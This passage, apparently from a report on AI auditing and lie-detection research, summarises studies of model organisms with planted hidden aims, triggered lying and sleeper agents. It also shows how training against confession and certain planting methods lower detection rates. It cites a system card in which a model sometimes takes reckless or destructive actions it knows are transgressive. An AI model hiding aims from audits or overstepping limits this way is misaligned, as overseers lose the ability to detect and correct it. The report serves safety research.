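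Anchor codes also did poorly in Alpman and Altun's comparison. On a test of malicious instructions hidden in prompts, they scored 0.43 in plain form and 0.61 after centring, while rotations scored 0.85. An inverted detector is worse than a useless one because it labels lies as honest and honest answers as lies. Someone with no labelled lies from the new model could not tell that the detector was inverted.

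### Planted behaviours on one base model

Researchers test auditing tools by planting a hidden aim in a model and checking which tools recover it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models, often called model organisms, one for each combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of teaching them and two ways of training the model not to confess. The behaviours include flattery, made-up citations and a secret preference for one country's interests. The researchers taught each behaviour to some models through example conversations and to others through invented documents that describe it.

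An AI investigator questioned each model, with or without an extra tool, and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. With conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It had the model continue many different pieces of raw text and didn't use the model's internals.

Success depended heavily on how the models were trained. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, but 22.2% on models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. Tools that use a model's internals raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, but lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points on both groups with the stronger training.

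These rates affect how reassuring a clean audit is. Suppose that 10% of models have a hidden aim and that an audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds 51% of hidden aims, a clean result lowers the chance that a model has one to about 5%. If it finds 22%, the chance is still about 8%. A real audit would provide weaker evidence, because an investigator who must make ten guesses will also make ten about a harmless model, which can produce false alarms.

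All 56 models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, so these differences come from training, not architecture. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that the tools may perform differently on other models. They also released versions of Qwen 3 14B with the same behaviours, but did not report how the tools perform on them. Running the same investigator on both sets would show whether the ranking of tools depends on the base model.

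### How the planting affects the tools

The way a hidden rule is planted can also damage the model and change the result. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined 80 of the Pando models, the small Gemma models with hidden decision rules. The released versions kept only 86% of the original model's score for chat quality. Wang and colleagues planted the same rules again by training on pairs of better and worse answers, which did less damage. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities recovered most. Its failure in the original Pando tests may therefore be partly due to damage from the training that planted the rules.

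A planted behaviour can also be too easy to detect. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes a setting of Liars' Bench in which the models answer wrongly only when the prompt opens with a trigger such as a formal greeting. Al Zami and colleagues ran the same conversations through the original Llama, which never learned to lie this way. Their detector scored 0.937 on the original model's activations and 0.943 on the lying version's. Because the trigger is visible in the text, the high score provides almost no evidence about a hidden state in the lying model.

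Al Zami and colleagues compared two base models on another planted behaviour. Versions of Llama and Mistral learned to falsely deny knowing the user's gender. The direction built from answerable and unanswerable questions scored 0.861 on Llama, slightly above the random range, and 0.440 on Mistral. A researcher who tested only Llama would have had some reason to trust a detector that fails on Mistral. However, the two versions may differ in how well they learned the behaviour, so the base model may not be the cause of the gap in scores.

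Detectors that work well on planted behaviours may not work on aims that arise on their own. Anthropic suspected that its probes for sleeper agents worked so well partly because of how it had inserted the trigger. It said that whether a model that became deceptive naturally would show such a clear signal was an open question.

### What developers do with a new model

A developer has full access to its own models, so it can refit its tools for each one. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of Anthropic's methods, the company trained a sparse autoencoder on a post-training snapshot of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for that model has sections on emotion probes and on signs that the model recognised a test without saying so.

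These tools now contribute to safety assessments. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's goals. Anthropic cites interpretability analyses as evidence that the model is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive.

Refitting avoids translating between models, but developers still need to test the new detector and its alarm threshold on the kinds of input it will receive. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google, 2026) found that existing designs for misuse probes struggled when inputs changed from short to long, and introduced new designs to handle this. For lie detectors, the results on Liars' Bench suggest testing several layers and several kinds of lie on each new model, including lies that use the same words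 as honest answers.
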